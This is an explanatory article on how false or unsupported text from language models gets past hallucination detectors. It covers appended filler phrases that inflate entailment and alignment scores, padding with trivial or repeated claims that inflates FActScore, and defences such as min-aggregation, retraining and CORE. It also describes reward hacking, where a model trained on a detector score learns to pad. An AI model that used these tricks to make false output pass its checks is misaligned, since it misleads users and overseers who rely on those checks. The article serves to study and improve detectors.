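# Evading hallucination detectors: how false text earns high faithfulness and consistency scores

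## What hallucination detectors score and what it means to evade one

A hallucination is a statement by a language model that is false or that its source does not support. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and automatic summaries, write fluently even when their facts are wrong, so the prose gives readers little warning of a wrong name or date. Checking every output by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers have built hallucination detectors, programs that score how well a text agrees with a source document, known facts, or other answers from the same model, and flag it when the score is poor. Some false texts still score well because of their wording, padding or order, or because the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

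### Faithful, factual, coherent

Faithfulness is a text's agreement with a given source, whether or not the source is true, while factuality is its agreement with the facts of the world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a news article reporting that the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claiming that the FDA rejected it. That summary is neither faithful nor factual. If the summary instead reported the approval correctly but added that Merck makes the vaccine, a detail missing from the article, the addition would be true but unfaithful. If the article itself had wrongly reported a rejection, a summary repeating that claim would be faithful but false.

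How often unsupported text is also false depends a lot on how much the source contains. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators mark the unsupported passages in one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. More than 70% of the summaries had at least one, and material added from outside the article was wrong over 90% of the time. So when the models of 2020 summarized whole news articles, the unsupported text was usually false.

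When the source is only a short reference answer, a detector can flag many correct answers. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, collected 900 answers by small open models to quiz-style questions and had a person label each one for factual correctness. They then used an entailment model (a model that estimates whether one passage implies another) to check each answer against the dataset's short reference answer. Of the 300 answers from one of the models, Llama-3-8B, about 166 were correct, and the entailment model flagged 155 of those. They explain that such a model cannot distinguish a false detail from a true one that the reference omits.

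A third word, coherence, causes much confusion. In ordinary English it suggests well-organised prose, and some evaluators use it that way. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had experts rate news summaries separately for coherence (structure) and consistency (agreement with the source). One summary containing the words "camera camera camera" scored the maximum 5.0 for consistency, but 3.3 for coherence and 1.7 for fluency.

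In work on hallucination detectors, "coherence" usually means a consistency score. *HalluScan* (2026) defines a "semantic coherence score" as the average similarity between the sentences of one response. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, classify coherence as a check of a model's output against itself. An answer can be consistent throughout and still be wrong. The instructions for a coherence rater in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) explicitly allow a score of 100 out of 100 for an answer that is entirely incorrect.

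### From a score to a verdict

A scorer is a program that gives a text a number for faithfulness, factuality or consistency. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, describe it as a function that takes a source and a text and returns a higher number the better the text agrees with the source. A factuality scorer may use an encyclopedia as the source, while some consistency scorers use a batch of other answers to the same question.

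A detector flags a text as hallucinated when the text scores below a chosen threshold. Valjakka and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 for the entailment model, so a text that scores 0.8 passes and one that scores 0.3 is flagged. Some researchers reverse the scale. In *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark of 16 detectors, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) give high scores to risky answers, so answers that score above the threshold are flagged.

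A hallucinated text that the detector does not flag is a false negative. If a detector flags 150 of the 200 false texts in a test set, the other 50 are false negatives, and the false-negative rate is 25%. Raising the threshold lowers that rate but also flags more true texts, sometimes far too many. On the Llama-3-8B answers, the entailment model missed only one of about 134 hallucinated answers but flagged nearly every correct one. ROUGE-L, an older measure of the word sequences that an answer shares with the reference, flagged just 15 correct answers at its best threshold but missed 70 hallucinated ones.

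*The Semantic Illusion* (2025) presents a detector whose false-negative rate stays under a limit chosen in advance. Such a guarantee normally holds only for texts that resemble those used to calibrate the detector, and someone trying to evade it has no reason to supply texts like that.

Because results depend so much on the threshold, researchers often report the AUC instead, which is the chance that a scorer ranks a random true text above a random false one. If two true texts score 0.9 and 0.6, and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the true text scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs (all except 0.6 and 0.7), so the AUC is 75%. Guessing gives 50%. A scorer can have a high AUC and still miss one kind of false text every time, if that kind is rare in the test set.

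### Four families of detector

Entailment and alignment scorers compare a text directly with a source. SummaC runs an entailment model on each sentence of a summary. AlignScore also works sentence by sentence, using a model tuned on a range of related tasks, and MiniCheck uses a model tuned on synthetic examples of supported and unsupported claims. These models are small and specialised, and they learn what counts as "support" from their training examples.

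Claim-by-claim checkers first split a text into subclaims, short statements that can be checked separately. FActScore, the best known of these checkers, uses a language model to split a long answer and then looks for evidence for each subclaim. Its score, called factual precision, is the share of subclaims that have support, so an answer with 18 supported subclaims out of 20 scores 90%.

Repeated-sampling methods need no source. They put the same question to the model several times and measure how well the answers agree, on the theory that answers stay the same when the model has learned the fact and vary when it is making something up. SelfCheckGPT checks whether the other answers support or contradict the first one. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures the spread. In an example from Pesaranghader and Li, four answers confirm that a bank's profit rose and one denies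 it, which gives an entropy of about 0.50. If all five had agreed, the entropy would have been zero.

The last family, LLM judges, consists of general-purpose language models prompted to rate or accept another text. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested one such judge, GPT-4o-mini, alongside SummaC, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Such a judge is easy to set up but very sensitive to the criterion in the prompt. When Valjakka and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 whether Llama-3-8B's answers agreed with the reference, it wrongly flagged 110 correct answers and missed one hallucinated answer. When they asked whether the answers were factually correct, it wrongly flagged 20 and missed 13.

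The families overlap (one version of SelfCheckGPT uses an entailment model to compare its samples), and they leave out some detectors, including methods Li and colleagues cover that use the probabilities a model assigned to its own words, or its internal activations. Those methods need access to the model that wrote the text, which an outside user of a commercial chatbot seldom has.

### When a miss counts as evasion

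Score inflation is a rise in score without a matching gain in truth or support. In a hand-picked AlignScore example from Ramprasad and Wallace, a sentence about the British release date of the PlayStation 4 scored 0.33 against its source. When they appended a sentence asserting that the summary entails what the document discusses, the score rose to 0.76. The added sentence gives no information about the PlayStation or anything else, but with a threshold of 0.5, text that would have been flagged would now pass.

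That is inflation, but it may not be evasion. Evasion requires that the score rises and that the text is still false (or, where the detector measures faithfulness, still unsupported). Ramprasad and Wallace do not record whether the source supported the release date. If it did, the padding only corrected a wrong flag. A rewrite can also change what a text claims. If somebody hedges a false claim until it becomes true, the text has improved and should score higher.

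The evasion rate is the share of flagged false texts that the detector no longer flags after a change that leaves them false. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 150 of 200 false texts. If someone adds a filler sentence to each of those 150 and 30 then pass, the evasion rate is 30 out of 150, or 20%. False negatives rise from 50 to 80, which is 40% of the false texts. Confirming that all 30 are still false takes a careful test design.

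The detector missed the first 50 before anybody changed them. Every detector has misses like these, and they may have nothing in common. It makes sense to call a miss evasion once someone can name a property behind it, such as a stock phrase, a repeated claim or an order of events, and adding that property to new false texts changes their scores too. This distinction is blurry, but the literature doesn't use a sharper one, and misses that look random may well share a property that nobody has spotted yet.

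Unlike hallucination detectors, detectors of AI-written text judge who wrote a text, so they should flag a correct encyclopedia entry from a chatbot but not a lie written by a person. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) describes prompts for rewriting scientific abstracts to evade such detectors, and checks the rewrites for invented content. One prompt led to more invention and omission than the rest, but neither invention nor omission correlated with the detectors' verdicts. Evading a hallucination detector also differs from tricking a model into hallucinating, because evasion starts after the false text exists. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studies how a reworded question can make a model hallucinate even when it has been given the right documents.

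### How such texts arise

The most obvious case is an author who wants a false text to pass. In computer security this is called an evasion attack, which NIST (2025), the American standards institute, defines as a change to an input that keeps it similar to the original but alters the model's prediction. NIST classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. White-box attackers know everything, including its training data and design. Black-box attackers know almost nothing but may be able to submit inputs and see the results, and gray-box attackers fall in between.

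An author of false texts could be anywhere on that range. Many detectors have public implementations, so the author can often test drafts on their own copy. Even access to scores alone helps a lot. Ramprasad and Wallace found one of their filler phrases by looking for word pairs that were typical of high-scoring summaries. The rewriting also takes little effort. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* cites 2025 work by Przybyła and colleagues in which language models wrote texts that were hard for misinformation detectors to classify correctly.

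A false text can also evade a detector without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer has a model write ten summaries and keeps the one with the highest score. If an accurate summary scores 0.70 and a false but well-padded one scores 0.75, the developer keeps the false one. Training a model with the score as its reward repeats this selection many times and reinforces whatever raises the score, whether accuracy or padding. In NIST's terms, the training procedure has query access, which it uses an enormous number of times, and it needs no information about how the detector works. When Maynez and colleagues distinguished faithful from factual summaries, they already proposed entailment as a criterion for training models and for choosing among their outputs.

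False text can also evade a detector by accident, without any access to the detector. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, studied how detectors perform when a user asks a model to reason step by step before answering. In their example, a model wrongly answers that the Earth is closest to the Sun in summer, and the detector rates the answer as a likely hallucination. When the model reasons first, it gives the same wrong answer, but the detector's hallucination score drops to an average level.

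The same effect appears across MMLU, a set of 14,042 exam questions. Step-by-step prompting raised the share that the model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered correctly from 54.6% to 77.4%. But the AUC of a simple detector, which scores each answer by the probability the model assigned to it, fell from 71.8% to 64.2%. Some of that fall could be because the easy errors had gone and the hard ones remained. However, on another question set, Cheng and colleagues found that wrong answers now got about as much probability as answers in general, whereas before they had tended to get less. Detectors that rely on internal signals or on the model's stated confidence declined most, while repeated-sampling methods declined less.

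### What a missed hallucination costs

Many chatbots now retrieve documents and write their answers from them. Zheng and colleagues describe systems that then check the answer against those documents and regenerate the parts that fail. If the scorer misses a hallucination, it goes uncorrected to the user, who may trust it more because it passed a check. Pesaranghader and Li give the examples of a chatbot that misstates the limits of an insurance policy and a legal tool that misreads a regulatory clause. Such errors can cause financial loss, regulatory breaches and reputational damage. Ramprasad and Wallace raise the same concern about medicine.

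A leaderboard ranks models by score, so a single missed hallucination has little effect on it. The ranking becomes misleading when one developer's model tends to produce the kind of text that the scorer overrates. Ramprasad and Wallace found that, for entailment-based and specialised scorers, adding filler phrases often raised scores more than replacing small summarisation models with much larger ones such as GPT-4. A customer who picks a model from such a leaderboard may be paying for one that ranks highly because of filler.

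When a detector's score is used as a training reward, each false text that scores well makes the model somewhat more likely to write others like it. The model can therefore learn to make the errors the detector misses. A developer who then evaluates the model with the same detector will see scores improve, even though the detector still misses those errors.

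## Filler sentences that raise entailment and alignment scores

Entailment models work badly as summary checkers when they are given the whole source and the whole summary at once. They learn mostly from pairs of single sentences and do poorly on anything much longer. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, give the example of a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no support in the source. A competitive entailment model given both full texts put the probability of entailment at 0.91.

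Laban and colleagues got better results by splitting both texts into sentences and comparing them pair by pair. The scorer then has to combine the pair scores into one. Most scorers take an average, so a few extra sentences that score well can offset the low score of a false one.

### From many pairs to one score

SummaC splits the source into M sentences and the summary into N, then runs the entailment model on every pair. Write E(i, j) for the probability that source sentence i implies summary sentence j. For each summary sentence, SummaC keeps only the best match in the source, and then it averages the best matches:

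support(j) = max over i of E(i, j)

score = (support(1) + support(2) + … + support(N)) / N

In the example from Laban and colleagues, the source has four sentences and the summary has three, so there are twelve pairs. The best matches for the summary sentences score 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The unsupported sentence now stands out, but the average is 0.67, so the summary would still pass a threshold of 0.5.

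This basic version is SummaC-ZS. A second version, SummaC-Conv, uses the entailment probabilities of all the source sentences, not only the best match. For each summary sentence, it sorts these probabilities into 50 bins, and a small trained layer turns the histogram into a score. It then averages the sentence scores, as SummaC-ZS does.

AlignScore works in much the same way. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024), it cuts the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the summary into sentences. A model scores each sentence against each chunk by the probability it assigns to the label "aligned". AlignScore keeps each sentence's highest score and averages these scores over the summary, so the formula above still holds if i counts chunks. The model was trained on 4.7 million examples from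 seven tasks, including entailment, question answering and paraphrase.

UniEval has no matching step. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, turn evaluation into a yes-or-no question about the text and its source, and compute the score from the probabilities that a language model gives to the two answers:

score = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

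If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.06 and "No" a probability of 0.02, the score is 0.75. UniEval also averages over sentences when it scores consistency with the source.

*MiniCheck* (2024) is the exception because its model gives a separate verdict on each sentence. A sentence passes if at least one source document supports it with a score above 0.5. The training examples should also make the model stricter within a sentence. GPT-4 wrote documents in which every fact in a claim needed two sentences to support it, then rewrote them without one of those sentences so that the claim was no longer supported. But anyone who wants one score for a whole summary still has to combine the sentence results.

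### What averaging does to a false sentence

Suppose a summary has one sentence that scores 0.9 and a false one that scores 0.1, for an average of 0.50. If someone adds three sentences copied from the source, each scoring 0.95, the average rises to (0.9 + 0.1 + 3 × 0.95) / 5 = 0.77, although the false sentence still scores 0.1.

If N sentences average m and the author adds k sentences that each score s, the new average is (Nm + ks) / (N + k). To reach a threshold t, the author needs N(t − m) / (s − t) extra sentences, rounded up. With a threshold of 0.7, the example needs 2 × 0.2 / 0.25 = 1.6, so two copied sentences are enough. A summary twice as long with the same average would need four. A single stock phrase therefore raises the average most for a one-sentence claim, where it makes up half of the sentences. Padding cannot raise the average above s.

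A detector that used the lowest sentence score instead of the average would give this summary 0.1, with or without the padding. But these models also underrate true sentences. Wang and colleagues found that AlignScore gave 0.98 to a correct claim that the Blue Ridge Mountains are typically 2,000 ft high, but 0.02 when they removed the comma from the number. In a ten-sentence summary whose other nine sentences score 0.95, the missing comma would lower the average only to 0.86. A detector that used the lowest score would give the summary 0.02 and flag it, even though it is entirely accurate.

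Longer texts are more likely to contain a true sentence that the scorer wrongly fails. If a scorer wrongly fails 5% of true sentences, independently of one another, then 14% of accurate three-sentence summaries and 40% of accurate ten-sentence summaries contain at least one such failure.

When Laban and colleagues tried the minimum in SummaC-ZS, its balanced accuracy fell from 72.1% to 68.8%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of consistent summaries that the detector passes and the share of inconsistent ones that it flags, so the drop doesn't show how much false alarms alone changed. The summaries also came from ordinary summarisation systems and weren't deliberately padded, so the test measures the accuracy lost on ordinary summaries but not how much the minimum helps against padding.

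*MiniCheck* tested GPT-4 and several specialised checkers under a rule that a sentence passed only if the checker approved every fact in it (usually two to four). Balanced accuracy rose by 1.2 points for SummaC-ZS and 1.1 for AlignScore, but fell by 3.3 for SummaC-Conv and 1.4 for the best MiniCheck model. The rule also multiplied the cost of checking by two to four.

### Scoring the wording instead of the claim

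Padding helps a false text only if the added sentences score well themselves. Sentences copied from the source deserve a high score, but sentences that contain no information often get one undeservedly, most likely because the models have learned to respond to wording that tends to appear in supported text.

In *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021) ran an early adversarial test of how much wording affects factuality checkers. They began with 140 mistakes by FactCC, a checker trained on artificially corrupted summaries, and turned the common causes into four automatic edits. One edit replaced a word with its antonym, which makes the claim false, and another cut a clause, which should leave it true. The other two changed numbers or names, which sometimes preserved the meaning. They applied each edit to six sets of claims and ran six checkers on the resulting 24 test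 sets.

A RoBERTa model trained on a standard entailment dataset accepted 92.9% of claims copied word for word from the source, but flagged only 12.4% of the false claims made by replacing one word with its antonym. The edits were automatic and imperfect. However, Chen and colleagues checked 50 examples of each kind by hand and found that over 90% had the right label, so labeling errors were far too rare to explain the result.

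FactCC's results suggest why. It accepted copied wording much more often than new wording, whether or not the claim was true. It accepted 72.5% of the copied sentences, but only 40.6% of claims taken from human-written reference summaries, which express the same kind of information in new words. With antonyms added, it flagged 34.9% of the copied sentences and 63.2% of the reference claims.

AlignScore came two years later and did well on standard benchmarks, but it still had this weakness. When Wang and colleagues changed "Marie Louise" to "Mari Louze" in a claim about Napoleon's wife, the score fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. Scoring a text by its lowest-scoring sentence would not help here, because the altered sentence passes on its own.

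Ramprasad and Wallace tested a wider group of scorers for the same weakness: SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck, the question-based scorer QuestEval, and GPT-4o-mini as an LLM judge. They first trained a small neural network to predict human verdicts from surface features alone, without analyzing what either text claimed. These features included the share of word pairs and names that a summary has in common with its source, the similarity of their sentences, the proportion of new words, and their relative length.

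They then sorted new summaries by how well the network classified them. Summaries it classified correctly with high confidence were easy, and those it misclassified with high confidence were hard. Those it classified with low confidence were medium, whether or not it classified them correctly. All six scorers had their highest AUC on the easy summaries. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv declined sharply on the medium ones, while the other four declined less there but performed poorly on the hard ones.

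A scorer that compared meanings perfectly should do equally well on all three groups, so this is decent evidence that the scorers rely on surface features. It is not conclusive, because mislabelled summaries would also be concentrated in the hard group. Chen and colleagues examined FactCC's apparent mistakes and attributed 9.8% of them to errors in the human labels.

Ramprasad and Wallace's second experiment is more direct. They took summaries that contained errors, along with versions that people had corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had a GPT-4 model rewrite the faulty summaries in eight ways that should not affect accuracy, such as paraphrasing, shortening, reordering, or adding an irrelevant sentence from the source. A good scorer should rate the corrected versions clearly higher than the faulty summaries, and the GPT-4 rewrites about the same as the faulty summaries.

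Only the GPT-4o-mini judge consistently rewarded fixing an error more than adding an irrelevant source sentence. QuestEval's scores hardly changed when errors were corrected. On the other four metrics, adding an irrelevant source sentence raised scores substantially, often as much as fixing the error did. Averaging sentence scores would produce this effect, because the copied sentence scores well and dilutes the faulty one.

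MiniCheck and UniEval often lowered their scores when a summary expressed the same fact with a "not" in it, which averaging doesn't explain. In one example, GPT-4 changed a statement that an author "mistakenly believed" a test was on a certain day to one that the author "did not realize" it wasn't. The rewrites are a weak point in the experiment because GPT-4 may have introduced some real errors, and Ramprasad and Wallace only spot-checked its work.

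### Phrases that outscore a summary

To look for wording that might raise scores, Ramprasad and Wallace searched each scorer's top-rated fifth of summaries for typical word pairs. The hundred strongest pairs included "the document" and "document discusses", which they joined into the filler fragment "the document discusses". They wrote a second filler, a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document, and adjusted its wording slightly for each scorer.

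Ramprasad and Wallace first submitted each filler on its own, in place of the summary. SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck scored these contentless phrases more than 0.2 higher, on average, than actual summaries of the documents. Adding the filler to the end of the summary raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a factual error, though corrections did not raise SummaC-Conv's score at all. The GPT-4o-mini judge's scores barely changed with either filler, but it has a separate weakness when the source contradicts what it learned in training.

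They also give four single-claim examples, which they describe as cherry-picked. One is the PlayStation claim from the previous section. In another, the MiniCheck score of a claim about the "structural memory" of water rose from 0.005 to 0.49. They also report the score of the filler alone, so readers can check how much of each rise averaging would explain.

| Scorer | Claim alone | Filler alone | Average of the two | Claim with filler |
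|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The MiniCheck and UniEval results match a plain average, so the claim's own score may not have changed. The AlignScore and SummaC-Conv results are well above the average, so each model must have scored the claim or the filler differently. The cause may be as trivial as punctuation. The PlayStation claim had no full stop when it stood alone but gained one when the filler followed it, and a comma can sharply change AlignScore's output. Four hand-picked examples aren't enough to determine the cause.

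Averaging cannot explain the column of scores for the filler alone. Three of the four examples used a sentence like "The summary entails the information the document discusses." Read literally, that is false of almost any summary, since the summary would have to include everything in the document. Yet the sentence scored between 0.93 and 0.99. The method therefore has two separate faults. The model gives a high score to an empty or even false sentence because of its wording, and averaging then raises the score of the claim next to it.

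### Whether padded text is a fair test

One objection is that nobody trained these scorers on fragments such as "the document discusses", so their output on such text is meaningless. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that people present the scorers, at least implicitly, as tools for any pair of document and summary. If the scorers are meant to work on any pair, it isn't clear what would count as out of distribution.

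The objection has some force against the fragment alone, which nobody would submit as a summary, but less against the padded summaries. Ramprasad and Wallace found the words of their first filler in real summaries that scored well, and the irrelevant source sentences in their earlier experiment were ordinary, grammatical and true. A developer who trains a model on the score also can't expect the model's outputs to stay within the range where the scorer works.

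Scorers can also fail on unpadded text if it comes from a different task. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared UniEval's consistency scorer with human labels on dialogue and question answering. On a ranking measure where chance is 0.50, the scorer averaged 0.50 across five sets of responses, with a low of 0.36. Its best result was 0.65, on two of the sets, but when Kulkarni and colleagues converted its scores on those two into labels, it marked every response as a hallucination. The test wasn't adversarial, but it suggests that such a scorer can be trusted only on a narrow range of text and that users can go outside that range without noticing.

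A more serious limitation of the filler results is that Ramprasad and Wallace report average score gains, which don't show how many false texts evade detection. Suppose 100 false summaries all score 0.20 and the detector flags anything below 0.5. If filler raises every score by 0.12, the detector still flags all 100. If it raises 25 of the scores by 0.48 and leaves the rest unchanged, the average gain is also 0.12, but 25 summaries pass. Even the increase from 0.005 to 0.49 in the water example would leave the claim below MiniCheck's usual threshold.

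The second pattern may be closer to the truth. According to *MiniCheck*, most fact-checkers return scores near the extremes of their range. If so, a modest average increase probably includes some large jumps. Ramprasad and Wallace show that filler inflates scores, but they average over accurate and inaccurate summaries together and set no threshold, so we can't tell from their results how many false summaries filler would get past a detector.

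### Defences

Scoring a text by its lowest-scoring sentence completely removes the benefit of padding, provided that the false sentence gets a low score. This is probably worth losing a few points of accuracy when false alarms do little harm, for instance when a flag only sends a summary to a human editor. It's a poor choice for long texts that nobody will review. The method also doesn't address misleading wording inside the false sentence, as with "Mari Louze".

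Ramprasad and Wallace recommend weighting sentences by importance, so that the score depends mainly on the core content of the summary. They did not build or test such a scorer. In the earlier summary, with sentences at 0.9 and 0.1, adding three empty sentences that each score 0.95 raises the average to 0.77. If the empty sentences have a tenth of the weight of the others, the average is only 0.56. But if the three added sentences are important points copied from the source, they keep their full weight and the average is 0.77 again, so padding with true claims needs a different remedy.

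Weighting also creates a new way to evade the detector. If the false sentence looks like a minor detail and gets a tenth of the true one's weight, the same two-sentence summary scores 0.83 without padding. A wrong dose in a medical summary could easily look like a minor detail.

A third option is to delete sentences that give no information about the subject before scoring the rest. A list of banned phrases would catch "the document discusses", but not another filler that Ramprasad and Wallace tried, "In any case, understanding complex topics requires a multifaceted approach." A broader filter might delete every sentence that shares no name, number or event with the source, but hallucinations often share nothing with the source either. In the three-sentence example from Laban and colleagues, deleting the unsupported sentence would raise the score from 0.67 to 0.985. That is harmless if the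 sentence is also removed from the summary, but if the filter only hides it from the scorer, the reader still gets the error, now in a summary with a nearly perfect score. The filter should therefore remove only sentences that make no claim at all, and identifying them would probably require a capable language model.

Retraining addresses the other fault, the high scores for misleading wording. Chen and colleagues retrained FactCC on half of its original data, with and without 34,912 extra examples made with their four edits. On one set of machine-written summaries, the share of antonym errors it detected rose from 9% to 80%, while its accuracy on the unedited summaries stayed at 88%. This is a big improvement, but the test used the same edits as the training.

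UniEval helps test whether the benefit carries over to other tricks. Zhong and colleagues made its false training examples with the edits from Chen and colleagues, though they count clause-cutting as a way to make a summary inconsistent, while Chen and colleagues use it to make claims that stay true. UniEval's scores still rose with filler, so training on swapped words evidently did not teach it to ignore empty sentences.

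Wang and colleagues retrained an AlignScore-style model on cleaner data plus examples with altered names and numbers. The new model gave "Mari Louze" 0.44 and the height without its comma 0.86, so it fixed both earlier scoring errors at a threshold of 0.5. Average AUC across four benchmarks rose from 79.6% to 83.1%, though the altered names and numbers accounted for only 0.8 points of that gain. The new model still averages over sentences, so three sentences copied from the source would dilute a false one's low score as before.

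## Trivial and repeated claims that raise factual precision

Claim-by-claim checkers also report an average, but over subclaims instead of sentences. The smaller unit matters because one sentence often contains both true and false claims. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people check biographies written by an early version of ChatGPT. The sentences contained about 4.4 subclaims each, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported subclaims. A checker that splits such a sentence can reject a wrong date and still give credit for the rest. But it gives every subclaim equal weight, however trivial, so a writer can raise the score of a text with a few errors by adding any number of obvious truths.

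### From a biography to a percentage

Once a language model has split the biography, FActScore uses a search tool to find Wikipedia passages for each subclaim, and a second language model reads them and answers whether the subclaim is true or false. If T is the number of subclaims and S the number that pass, then

factual precision = S / T

A model's overall score is the average score of the biographies it agreed to write. Min and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ones for three commercial systems. For each system, the best version of the automatic scorer came within two points of the human score.

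The human checkers could mark a subclaim as irrelevant to the biography, which they did for roughly 10% to 16% of subclaims, and the human scores count those as failures. The automatic version lacks this option and checks only whether a subclaim is true, so a true but irrelevant one passes.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, extends the method beyond biographies. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that SAFE extracts subclaims with FActScore's prompt, rewrites the vague ones so that they make sense alone, drops those it classifies as irrelevant, and checks the rest against Google Search results.

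Suppose a biography has ten subclaims and five pass, for a score of 50%. Adding fifteen trivial true subclaims, such as "She had a career", raises the score to 20 out of 25, or 80%, without correcting any of the five errors. Adding 40 would raise it to 90%. Averaged sentence scores can be raised the same way, but here every true subclaim counts as a full 1, so a writer who adds enough of them can bring the score arbitrarily close to 100%.

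The splitting step can add trivial claims even when the writer hasn't. In an example from Song and colleagues, SAFE splits one statement about Longwood House into four subclaims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. If the search results confirm only that it is a Napoleonic museum, the statement scores 50%, although its main point has no support.

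### Models that learned to pad

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, tested two ways to pad a biography. The first states things true of nearly anybody, such as that the footballer Adil Rami can move and has a reputation. The second paraphrases one safe fact, such as that he plays football, about twenty times.

They wrote a few examples of each style by hand and had Mistral-7B, a small open model, write similar biographies of about a thousand other people. They then fine-tuned Mistral and the older, much smaller GPT-2 on the results, so that both models would write this way when asked for an ordinary biography. Mistral's FActScore rose from 54.0% to 83.0% with uninformative biographies and to 78.0% with repetitive ones. GPT-2 scored 82.2% with uninformative biographies, far above Mistral's original 54.0%, but only 35.4% with repetitive ones. Jiang and colleagues suspect that GPT-2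 often couldn't produce even one fact worth repeating.

Neither model received a FActScore result during training. They only learned a style, so any writer who knew the trick could get roughly the same gains. A more capable checker wouldn't help much, because the padding is true and the checker is right to accept it.

The gain is also smaller when ordinary answers already score high. On medical questions, Mistral's ordinary answers scored 83.4% on SAFE, and uninformative answers scored 83.6%.

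This inflates scores but is not evasion, since a biography made of platitudes contains few falsehoods. Jiang and colleagues' second experiment comes closer to evasion. They took the supported subclaims from ordinary biographies, had GPT-3.5 falsify about half of them, merged the result into a readable text, and appended sentences from the padding models. With fewer than ten of these sentences added, the corrupted biographies scored higher on FActScore than the clean ones, even though every planted error remained. The experiment gives no evasion rate because they compared average scores and set no threshold, but a ranking based on these scores would have put the corrupted biographies first.

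### How CORE chooses what to count

Jiang and colleagues built CORE to defend against both tricks. After the text is split into subclaims, CORE selects a subset of them for the fact-check. The base metric then measures the supported share of that subset.

An entailment model first checks each subclaim against the sentence it came from, because the splitting step sometimes produces subclaims that the sentence doesn't support. The user sets the minimum share of selected subclaims that must pass this check, which allows for some mistakes by the entailment model.

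The same kind of model then compares the subclaims with each other. If one implies another, CORE can select at most one of the two. Twenty paraphrases of "Adil Rami plays football" all imply each other, so CORE keeps at most one.

Next, every subclaim gets a weight for how informative it is. For biographies, Jiang and colleagues wrote nine "bleached" claims that hold for almost anyone with a biography, including that the person exists, breathes and is famous. A model estimates the probability of the subclaim given each bleached claim, and the weight is the negative logarithm of the highest probability:

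weight(c) = −log (max over h of P(c | h))

A subclaim with a probability of 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.05 gets about 3.0. A second entailment model identifies subclaims that follow directly from a bleached claim. CORE also subtracts a small constant from every weight, so the least informative subclaims have negative weights.

Finally, an optimiser picks the set with the highest total weight that satisfies both rules. With x(i) = 1 for a selected subclaim and 0 for the rest, it solves

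maximise weight(1)·x(1) + … + weight(N)·x(N)

subject to x(i) + x(j) ≤ 1 whenever subclaim i implies j or j implies i, and to the minimum share of faithful subclaims. Subclaims with negative weights only lower the total, so the optimiser leaves them out. In the earlier example, the fifteen platitudes would disappear and the biography would be back at 50%.

The weights also matter when a text contains no deliberate padding. Michael Collins was the command module pilot of Apollo 11 in 1969. Suppose a biography gives the year as 1970, and the splitter produces four subclaims: that he was the command module pilot of Apollo 11 in 1970, the command module pilot of Apollo 11, a command module pilot, and a pilot. Only the first is false, so FActScore gives 75%. Each subclaim implies the next, so CORE can keep only one. Without weights it might keep "he was a pilot" and give 100%, but with them it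 should keep the most specific subclaim, the false one, and give zero.

CORE treats guesses similarly. A writer who doesn't know how a coin landed could claim heads and tails separately and score 50% precision. CORE replaces two claims with their compound when the compound is less probable than the product of their probabilities, so it would score "heads and tails" as one false claim and give no credit.

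### What CORE does to padded and ordinary text

Jiang and colleagues ran several metrics with and without CORE. The table gives Mistral's scores, first without CORE and then with it.

| Topic and metric | Ordinary | Uninformative | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0% → 49.6% | 83.0% → 36.2% | 78.0% → 21.9% |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7% → 61.3% | 84.8% → 29.6% | 80.6% → 14.5% |
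| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 81.5% → 79.7% | 88.7% → 40.4% | 87.9% → 26.4% |
| Geography, FActScore | 79.9% → 78.3% | 86.7% → 53.7% | 84.9% → 32.7% |
| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4% → 71.3% | 83.6% → 4.2% | 87.3% → 1.8% |

The padded texts score higher than the ordinary ones in every row without CORE, but well below them once CORE is applied. In the corruption test, no amount of padding raised the CORE-adjusted score above that of the clean biographies.

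A CORE score of 21.9% for a repetitive biography doesn't mean that 78% of the biography is false. A text that repeats one true fact should, if anything, score 100% once the duplicates are removed. Perhaps the optimiser selects the most surprising paraphrase, which is also the one most likely to have picked up an unsupported detail. So CORE is useful for ranking padded text lower, but its score is not a more accurate estimate of how much of the text is true.

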